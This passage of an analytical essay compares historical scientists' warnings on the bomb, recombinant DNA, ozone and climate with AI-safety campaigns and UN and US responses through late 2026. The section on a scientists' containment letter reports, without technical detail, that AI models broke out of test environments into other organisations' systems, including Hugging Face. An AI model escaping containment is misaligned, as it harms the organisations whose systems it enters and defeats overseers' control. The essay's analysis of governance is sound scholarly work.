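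On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists that NASA had organised, reported that ozone was falling beyond Antarctica too. Over much of the northern hemisphere it had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by as much as 6 per cent in winter. The report came six months after the Montreal Protocol was agreed and a day after the US Senate approved it, so Sunstein is wrong to list it among the findings that paved the way for the treaty.

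The panel's main effect was on DuPont. On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had written to senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a campaign group's pamphlet, quotes the letter as proof of bad faith. McFarland had been the only industry scientist on the panel. After the panel reported, he and Steed advised the company to cut production, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

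It is hard to explain the timing of DuPont's decision to leave the market without the panel's report. Twenty days earlier, the chairman had been defending the product in writing, and nothing else of comparable importance had happened in between. But the science may not have been the only reason for leaving. Maxwell and Briscoe think the panel's announcement only sped up a departure that DuPont had already chosen, and an executive argued that if DuPont hesitated, another producer would leave first and take the credit. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody mentioned money the week of the decision, which may well be true, since the company had already worked out the finances in 1986.

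### Bringing in everyone else

A treaty among rich countries would have done little for the ozone layer if Chinese and Indian factories had made the CFCs that American and European ones gave up. The Domestic Policy Council's memorandum shows that American officials considered this from the start. They wanted trade rules that would stop countries from profiting by staying out of the treaty and protect American industry from foreign firms that ignored the limits, and only the Commerce Department had doubts.

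The protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that built refrigerators for export and preferred to keep using CFCs would lose little by staying out while the treaty had few members. Once the United States, Japan and the European Community belonged, it would lose most of its best customers, and each new member would shrink the remaining market. To ensure that the big markets were included from the start, negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues add that many of the developing world's CFC-using factories belonged to multinational companies that had their headquarters in member countries and exported to them.

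India and China also complained, reasonably, that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90 per cent of the problem. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and let them increase their use of CFCs within limits in the meantime, but India and China still stayed out because they wanted money and technology. George H. W. Bush's administration at first refused to pay anything extra, but relented shortly before governments met in London in June 1990.

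At that meeting they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching factories in developing countries to safer chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had refused to join when the treaty had trade restrictions but no fund, so the money was probably decisive. The restrictions still mattered, because they made staying out steadily more expensive while the two governments bargained. Companies such as DuPont opposed being forced to license their patents, and the treaty did not require it.

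### What the scientists contributed

Peter Haas, who did much to develop the idea of epistemic communities, used the ozone treaty as one of his main examples. In his account, a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and held decision-making positions. The network did exist, but *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's members, lists Benedick, the chief US negotiator, and his superior John Negroponte alongside Molina, Rowland, Crutzen and Farman. Counting the negotiator as an expert makes it almost true by definition that experts shaped the American position. Most of the scientists on the list were also active in 1982, when Washington ignored them, so their presence alone cannot explain what changed.

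Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that how people framed the science mattered more than whether they agreed on it. In 1986, for example, scientists at DuPont and the EPA used similar models and accepted much the same chemistry, yet DuPont concluded that the world needed a freeze and the EPA that it needed an 85 per cent cut. DuPont was asking how much CFC emission could safely continue, while EPA officials were asking what it would take to stop chlorine from building up. Because CFCs last so long, natural processes remove only a small part of what people release. If they remove 15 tonnes for every 100 that factories emit, chlorine keeps accumulating until emissions fall to 15, whatever the models predict about ozone. The EPA's framing therefore avoided relying on the estimates that had embarrassed the agency a few years before.

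Framing does not fully explain the outcome, though. It worked in 1986 partly because the joint assessment had made it hard to claim that unlimited growth was safe. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is the fullest history of the treaty, puts more weight on such assessments. In the early 1980s each side could quote the national report that suited it, but after 1986 they all had to respond to the same international report. Parson's account fits the record well, including the behaviour of DuPont, whose scientists followed the assessment's methods closely when they advised the company to accept limits. Yet even Parson does not think that the assessment produced the 50 per cent cut. He attributes that mainly to a group of activist American officials who took what he calls "an extreme negotiating position" and held it for months.

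The scientists discovered the problem, and without them there would have been no aerosol ban, no lawsuit and no treaty in the 1980s. They had much less influence on the size of the cuts, which depended on the officials, the Senate and the chemical companies.

Technical experts had their greatest influence on the cuts after 1987. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, set up panels in 1988 to advise the treaty's members on the science, effects, economics and technology. He invited engineers from industry and the armed forces onto the technology panel, especially from organisations that were already trying to stop using CFCs. Parson argues that these panels enabled governments to keep tightening the limits, because the people who said a change was feasible were often the people who would have to make it.

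Falkner warns that this gave companies great power over what governments considered feasible. DuPont used it to argue for substitutes that still did some damage to ozone, and that it hoped would replace up to 40 per cent of CFC sales. But the electronics firms that bought CFCs to clean circuit boards had engineers too, and many of them switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make boards that did not need cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Sales to these firms had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

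## Which conditions explain the successes once the failures are counted?

People remember Pugwash, Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol because they achieved something. That makes the three a poor guide to what caused their success, since failed campaigns may have had the same features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists ran 100 campaigns against dangerous technologies and that 10 succeeded. All 10 had an open letter with famous signatures, but so did 81 of the 90 failures. Campaigns with a letter then succeeded about 11 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for all campaigns. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that letters work, because every success had one.

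Failures are harder to study than successes because they leave fewer records, and some warnings are classified. But three failures are well documented, and they had some of the features that admirers of Pugwash, Asilomar and the Montreal Protocol praise. Two come from the first year of the atomic age, and the third is the long effort to limit climate change.

### Two warnings from inside the bomb project

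In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tried to stop their government from dropping it on Japan without warning. Their chairman, James Franck, had a Nobel Prize in physics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island".

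The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not the government hoped for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. If it did, the attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. If it did not, revealing the bomb would immediately start an arms race, so the United States should delay revealing it while it built a larger lead. The report also explained why neither secrecy nor control of uranium could preserve an American monopoly, and estimated that other countries might overcome the head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

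Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) says an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town. Franck gave the report to an assistant instead. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson ever saw the report, and the committee advising him had already recommended an attack without warning.

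Stimson's committee had its own scientific panel. Four days after Franck's trip, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that scientists' opinions were "not unanimous" and that they themselves saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The panel's other two members were Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, so an official who preferred their advice to Franck's could not easily be accused of ignoring the experts.

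Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. In the spring he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it on. On 17 July Szilard and 69 colleagues asked Harry Truman, in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the Allies had published in detail. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, which led to him. He didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, when an assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never read it.

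These scientists were eminent, knew more about the bomb than almost anyone, and turned out to be right about the arms race, but they did not even gain access, the first of the four steps of leverage. Access might not have helped much. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos who heard of the petition, believed that the military had made its decision long before. The government had listened in 1939, when Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on a bomb, but by 1945 he was asking it to hold back a finished weapon in the middle of a war. Secrecy also left the scientists no chance of public support, which the ozone chemists had from the start.

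### A plan that scientists wrote and a government adopted

Hiroshima ended the secrecy, and the scientists' position improved quickly. By the end of 1945 they had formed groups to campaign for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 Byrnes, who had turned Szilard away, set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to design a system of control. The committee asked a group of consultants for a plan. Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, had to teach the others how atomic energy worked before he could draft the proposal, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies.

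The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal plan was based on the view that inspecting national programmes would never be enough. It would therefore have given all dangerous work to a United Nations authority, which would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Governments could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. Its plants would be spread over many countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and every government seized the plants on its soil, none would be far ahead. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness rather than immediate punishment. It also relied on Oppenheimer's mistaken belief that mixing another isotope into reactor fuel would make it useless for weapons.

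Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also wanted the plan to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. If the Americans had walked out after the survey, they would have learned Soviet secrets and given up almost nothing. The scientists disliked Baruch's appointment but could do little about it because they were outside the small circle around Truman that made such decisions.

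Five days after Baruch spoke in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm first and trust that nobody else was building them.

By Time's count, the UN Atomic Energy Commission met 82 times in 28 weeks. On 30 December 1946 it adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) noted that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. Because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *International control*.

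Soviet documents suggest that a better draft would not have saved the Baruch Plan. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the timing was probably not a coincidence, so Skobeltsyn may have got his words into an official text. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

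Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes, so the case cannot establish that the dispute over inspection was decisive. It does show that scientists can have access, a place on the agenda and a large part in an official proposal, and still fail because two rivals each fear going first. The 1963 test ban covered only tests that could be monitored without inspectors, which supports the idea that verification mattered, although leaving underground tests legal also allowed both militaries to keep developing weapons.

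### Strong science and an expensive product

Climate science has had the kind of assessment that worked well for ozone, on a much larger scale. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, a year after they signed the Montreal Protocol. It has reported regularly since 1990, with growing confidence that people are warming the planet, and governments approve its summaries line by line. Governments adopted a climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, with binding emissions cuts for rich countries, in 1997.

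In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that exempted developing countries from emissions limits or seriously harmed the American economy. President Bill Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets, and the United States has left it twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

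Better assessments could not make up for the difference in cost. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and the alternatives were expensive in the 1990s. Unlike DuPont, which made many other chemicals, a coal company had little else to sell. Oil, coal and car companies funded the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding cuts throughout the decade. Trade rules like Montreal's would also have been much harder to write, because nearly everything countries trade takes fossil fuel to make.

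Governments did not lack agreed measurements either. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and governments do not dispute the figures. Common measurements help states that already want to cooperate. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Particles to Policy*, arguing from the Montreal Protocol and nuclear safeguards that shared technical measurements have made cooperation between states possible. (Three of the four work for Stardust Labs, a company that wants its particles considered for cooling the planet.)

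The Montreal Protocol met resistance like that facing climate agreements, on a smaller scale, over methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers used to sterilise soil and that also destroys ozone. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005. American growers, especially strawberry growers, obtained exemptions for years afterwards by arguing that a ban would disrupt their markets, though workable alternatives existed. The treaty and its expert panels were the same as for CFCs, but the growers had nothing to gain from the change and were well organised. A substitute seems to help much more when somebody powerful expects to make money from it.

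Climate policy has partly succeeded, though. The price of solar power has collapsed, partly because governments that took the science seriously subsidised it for decades, and emissions in Europe and the United States are well below their peaks. Scientists fairly quickly gained access to policymakers, got climate change onto political agendas and secured treaties, but changes in behaviour came late and have been too small. The high cost of substitutes for fossil fuels delayed the response but didn't prevent it, and advocacy helped to lower that cost.

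### Eight conditions, six cases

Together, the cases suggest eight conditions that might help a warning succeed. Each needs a definition strict enough that a case can fail to meet it.

1. Checkable evidence: people who distrust the scientists can confirm the danger or its early effects for themselves before they have to decide.
2. Expert agreement: most specialists accept the same account of the danger, including those who work for the government or firms concerned.
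3. Control over the practice: the people who give the warning can stop the dangerous activity themselves.
4. An affordable substitute: users can get most of what they want in another way at a bearable cost, and no powerful producer expects to lose heavily.
5. Benefit from acting alone: by its own estimate, the leading state comes out ahead even if no other state follows.
6. Verification: each party can detect a serious breach in time to respond, by means that the others accept.
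7. A channel between rivals: experts from opposing states meet repeatedly and report to their own governments.
8. Allies inside government: officials who can draft or block a decision take up the scientists' case.

The table rates each condition as it stood when governments were deciding. For Pugwash, it covers the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

| | Petitions, 1945 | Atomic control, 1946 | Pugwash, 1963 and 1972 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Ozone, 1974–87 | Climate, since 1988 |
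|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No effect on the decision | No agreement | Two treaties, scientists' share disputed | Halt, then official rules | Treaty with binding cuts | Treaties, but higher world emissions |
| Checkable evidence | Absent: the bomb was secret | Present: two ruined cities | Partial: fallout was measurable, the case against missile defence was theoretical | Absent: the hazard was a guess | Partial: ozone loss measured, cause unproven | Present: long public records |
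| Expert agreement | Absent: the official panel disagreed | Present: leading US physicists backed control | Partial: some prominent physicists objected | Partial: agreement on caution, not on the risk | Present: joint assessment of 1986 | Present: IPCC reports |
| Control over the practice | Absent: the army had the bombs | Absent | Absent | Present: they ran the experiments | Absent | Absent |
| Affordable substitute | Partial: a demonstration, which the panel doubted would work | Absent: nothing replaced the bomb | Partial: underground tests stayed legal, missile defences were unreliable | Present: weakened bacteria | Present: DuPont expected to profit | Partial: expensive at first, cheaper since |
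| Benefit from acting alone | Absent: officials expected to lose American lives | Absent: disarming first was dangerous | Absent: each side wanted the other bound | Present: rules protected people near US laboratories | Present: benefits far above costs | Absent in Washington's estimate |
| Verification | Not needed: one government's decision | Absent: no scheme both sides accepted | Present: each could watch from outside | Partial: grant conditions and publication | Partial: self-reporting, with air samples as a check | Partial: fuel use is easy to count, forests are not |
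| Channel between rivals | Absent | Absent: official talks only | Present: the conferences | Partial: Soviet biologists came, weapons work went on | Present: joint assessments and workshops | Present: the IPCC |
| Allies inside government | Absent: Byrnes and Groves stood in the way | Partial: Acheson, until Baruch took over | Present: Wiesner under Kennedy | Present: NIH | Present: State Department and EPA | Partial: they came and went with presidents |

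Allies inside government were present in all three successes and not fully present in any of the failures. But they do not seem to be enough by themselves. Clinton's vice-president, Al Gore, had campaigned on climate change for years, and the Senate still voted 95 to 0. All three successes also left users or governments with an acceptable alternative, such as weakened bacteria or underground tests.

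The biologists succeeded without checkable evidence, probably because they were the only group that controlled the dangerous practice. People need less proof to interrupt their own work than someone else's. The Pugwash treaties came about although neither superpower wanted to bind itself alone, and each side could see whether the other complied. Verification and a benefit from acting alone may therefore partly substitute for each other, since a government has little need to verify that others comply unless its own benefit depends on their restraint. The atomic plans of 1946 offered neither verification nor a benefit from acting alone.

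Evidence and expert agreement, which scientists are best placed to supply, seem less decisive than their prominence in campaigns suggests. Both were present in 1946 and have been strong for climate, but they did not make up for expensive action or a rival that nobody trusted. Without them, scientists will still usually struggle to get a hearing, as Franck did.

The table can't prove any of this. Eight conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and there are only six cases. The list of conditions also comes from the same history it is supposed to explain, so a good fit is unsurprising. Some ratings are debatable, such as counting DuPont's unfinished compounds as a substitute in 1987. The three contrast cases are all famous failures, and two concern the same weapon, so they aren't a random sample.

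The outcomes in the table also concern rules, some of which scientists may have done little to bring about. A state that benefits from acting alone might act without any campaign once it knows of the danger.

### What an analogy can be used for

Researchers who draw lessons for AI from older technologies know about some of these problems. Hatz's review of nuclear analogies cites the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the struggle over atomic control is in a sense one observation, because a single large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn more from how officials formed beliefs and responded to news than from how the struggle ended.

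Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A country gains little from more warheads once it can surely strike back after an attack, but nobody has found a point at which more AI stops being useful. Another difference is that the negotiators of 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Other differences make cooperation look easier now, since Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

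*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive technology. Its main lesson is that verification is essential, and one of its examples is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to visit chemical plants, but the United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about companies' secrets.

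All five arrangements were established, so comparing them shows more about how agreements are maintained than about how they are reached. Even there, inspection has a mixed record. It can reveal a breach, but it cannot keep a government in a treaty that it wants to leave. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed the violations. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

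A single failure can also support several lessons. In the 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* offered the events of 1946 as lessons for the next arms talks with Moscow. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty and calls for AI agreements that make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that narrow, targeted enforcement may be more realistic than one powerful monopoly. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control for new technologies. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will never regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. These lessons would lead to quite different treaties, yet all of them are consistent with the history of 1946.

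Hatz's point that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness partly answers such objections. An analogy can suggest a mechanism, which people can then look for in a new case. The first step of the Baruch Plan would have let one side collect the other's secrets and leave, and anyone drafting a staged agreement for any technology can check for the same flaw. Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China supplies another mechanism. Sharing complex safety technology requires close technical contact, which exposes sensitive information, so it takes more trust than sharing simple technology. A researcher could test that on other technologies without assuming that they resemble nuclear weapons in any other way.

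This defence is sound, but it limits what a campaigner can claim. A mechanism shows how something could happen without showing how often it does, and two mechanisms may work against each other. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, modelled a race with features of both arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Whether that effect outweighs the direct benefit of safer systems depends on facts about the new technology that we can't learn from nuclear history.

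## What have AI scientists organised since 2025, and how have governments answered?

AI scientists have borrowed two forms from the earlier campaigns: the short public statement, like the 1955 manifesto, and the long expert report, like the 1986 ozone assessment. Anyone can publish a statement demanding anything, but officials can ignore it. The expert reports have the backing of governments or the United Nations, but mostly avoid making demands. The US government has rejected international rules of the kind proposed in the statements and voted against the UN's expert panel, though it has admitted that AI carries some risks.

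### Four statements

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, asks for an international agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The number of prominent signatories has grown from about 200 to more than 300, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer noted that none of the three companies' chief executives did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both backed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority, as Jackson (2025) points out in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, but that statement did not ask for binding measures.

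The campaign gives examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or on building systems that nobody can shut down immediately if people lose control of them, but it does not specify which ones governments should adopt. This made it easier to collect signatures, because signatories such as a former president of Ireland and the chief scientist of OpenAI did not have to agree about autonomous weapons, but it also left governments with no specific proposal to accept or refuse.

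The organisers suggested that governments endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, work out a fuller set at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Their later account mentions a workshop during the New Delhi summit but no endorsement by the governments there. It also reports that the same six kinds of risk came up "independently" at every workshop, but this is weak evidence of agreement among governments because the campaign itself organised the workshops.

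The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. It makes a simpler demand, that superintelligence be banned until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or decide that scientists agree. More than 71,000 people have signed it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists early signatories from across American politics, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser. Russell had also wanted signatories from across the political spectrum in 1955.

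The institute had made a similar demand in a 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, that letter had no effect on the industry's pace. No government is known to have taken up the new demand. In November 2026 a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. But she was sharing an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who had warned about losing control of such systems, so it is hard to attribute her call to the statement.

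*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published by a coalition in March 2026, presents a choice between AI that replaces people and concentrates power, and AI that helps people and protects their liberty. The Future of Life Institute summarises its demand as AI that serves humanity. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It is hardly a scientists' statement, and no official reply to it is known. But the organisers may have chosen their partners well, because unions and churches can reach voters whom professors do not. Pugwash never had a mass following, whereas the ozone chemists had the support of millions of shoppers who stopped buying aerosol sprays.

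### The letter about containment

On 13 October 2026 more than 400 scientists from 34 countries published a much more specific letter. That summer, AI models had broken out of their test environments and into the systems of other organisations, among them Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) sets out the letter's three proposals:

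- Companies that develop models capable of cyberattacks should contain them much more securely. The safest course for now is to cut them off from the internet.
- Governments should work with AI and security experts to create an international body, which would set standards for running models that do need a connection.
- Developers should report every containment failure to that body, and eventually to the public.

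The request in this statement, unlike those in the other three, is for something an engineer can check, and its claim about the danger is modest. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but did not sign, has also argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, but he concludes that they reveal little about existential risk. A person could accept his view and still want the failures reported, as airlines report near misses.

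News reports on the letter also covered official positions in Canada, the EU and the United States. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) suggests that the solution "may already be in the works", because Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports. CNA reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Trump administration had just restored the British institute's early access to American models.

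None of these was a reply to the letter, which came out on 13 October. Solomon had floated his idea by 30 September, Virkkunen spoke on 9 October, and the administration acted on 11 October. Officials may have known the letter was coming, or heard the same arguments from its signatories in private. The simpler explanation is that they and the scientists were reacting to the same break-ins.

### Reports that inform but do not prescribe

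The three main assessments differ in who chooses the experts and what those experts may say.

| | Who chooses the experts | What they may say | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio leads the writers, and governments nominate an advisory panel | What the evidence shows and where experts already agree | Governments at the AI summits |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government convenes them | Which research matters most | Anyone, but no government has to reply |
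| UN scientific panel | The secretary-general recommends them, and the General Assembly appoints them | Findings that are relevant to policy but prescribe nothing | A yearly dialogue open to all UN members |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, in Britain in 2023. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, 96 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated its advisory panel. Foxxe Labs' *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the figures for the next edition at 29 countries and more than 100 experts.

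Bommasani calls this report the best summary of evidence available for AI policy, but argues that it has no procedure for turning disagreement into consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, take on that job and learn from the climate panel, whose authors debate their differences repeatedly and state remaining doubts on fixed scales. The AI report's writers also use their own judgement about sources instead of requiring peer review. This is hard to avoid when companies publish much of the evidence themselves, but a hostile official could easily object to it.

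The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore's government held in May. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as an agreement on research priorities, "not a policy document". Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The contributor list also includes the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea and the EU's AI Office, but no US government agency.

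Rival companies could agree on research priorities because they gave up little by doing so. The Consensus explains that safety research is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It still comes close to a policy demand when it says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. It leaves others to say what those incentives should be.

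The UN panel has the most official standing. UN members agreed to create it in September 2024, before the statements of 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and shorter thematic briefs. The panel may therefore explain which red lines scientists could verify, as the Red Lines campaign hoped it would, but it may not tell governments to adopt them. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in their personal capacity.

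The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. TNW's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reports the panel's finding that about three quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems is in the United States, and about 90 per cent is in the United States and China combined. Governments discussed the findings in Geneva a few days later. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, UN secretary-general António Guterres highlighted the speed of AI development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods. He did not include loss of control, which had alarmed many of the scientists most. A panel that covers every opportunity and risk of AI for 193 governments will find it hard to keep their attention on one danger.

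At an event in New York in September, several panel members also criticised apocalyptic language about AI. Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. He wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. That is sensible advice for an expert panel, but a campaign that followed it strictly would struggle to get front-page coverage.

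Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, co-chairs the UN panel, and signed the Red Lines call, the superintelligence statement and the containment letter. The Red Lines campaign reports that the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report recognises red lines as an emerging idea in governance, but it is partly citing its own supporters, because Bengio and the report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, both signed the call. This doesn't make the assessments wrong, since Bengio is the most cited living scientist and an obvious choice for all these jobs. But governments that doubt him will also doubt several of the reports he works on.

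Unlike any of these efforts, the 1986 ozone assessment gave American officials who wanted a treaty an agency of their own government to cite in arguments with their colleagues, because NASA had helped to organise it.

### The American record from Paris to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris told the first AI summit that AI risks included threats to humanity as a whole. In February 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety. The United States then refused to sign the summit's joint statement. The refusal is weaker evidence of opposition to AI safety than campaigners sometimes suggest, because the statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text had too little on national security.

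Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, said the United States supported cooperation among "likeminded nations". It said too many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct with foreign cultural agendas, or positions influenced by Chinese companies. In August, however, the UN General Assembly founded the scientific panel through a resolution adopted without a vote, which means the United States did not insist on one.

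On 12 February 2026, when the UN General Assembly met to appoint the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel, the American representative asked for a recorded vote. She called the panel and its dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to a Russian member with ties to a state bank.

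Later that month, at the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI outright, but the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

Trump stated his position most clearly on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The Red Lines campaign had hoped for a global agreement by the end of the year, six weeks later.

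In the same speech, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. Other American decisions show that the administration acknowledges some of the risks. In September it persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord, and in October it let British testers back in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from their talks mentions this.

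The administration does accept some international arrangements. Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration in San Francisco. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for protecting sensitive technology and securing supply chains. Washington seems willing to coordinate with friendly countries in ways that protect its lead, but not to accept limits on what American companies may build.

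The Red Lines campaign counts Vance, Pope Francis and China's premier, Li Qiang, among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI. Vance may have expressed such support since the Paris summit, but his government has not adopted that position.

### Closer to Reagan than to McCarthy

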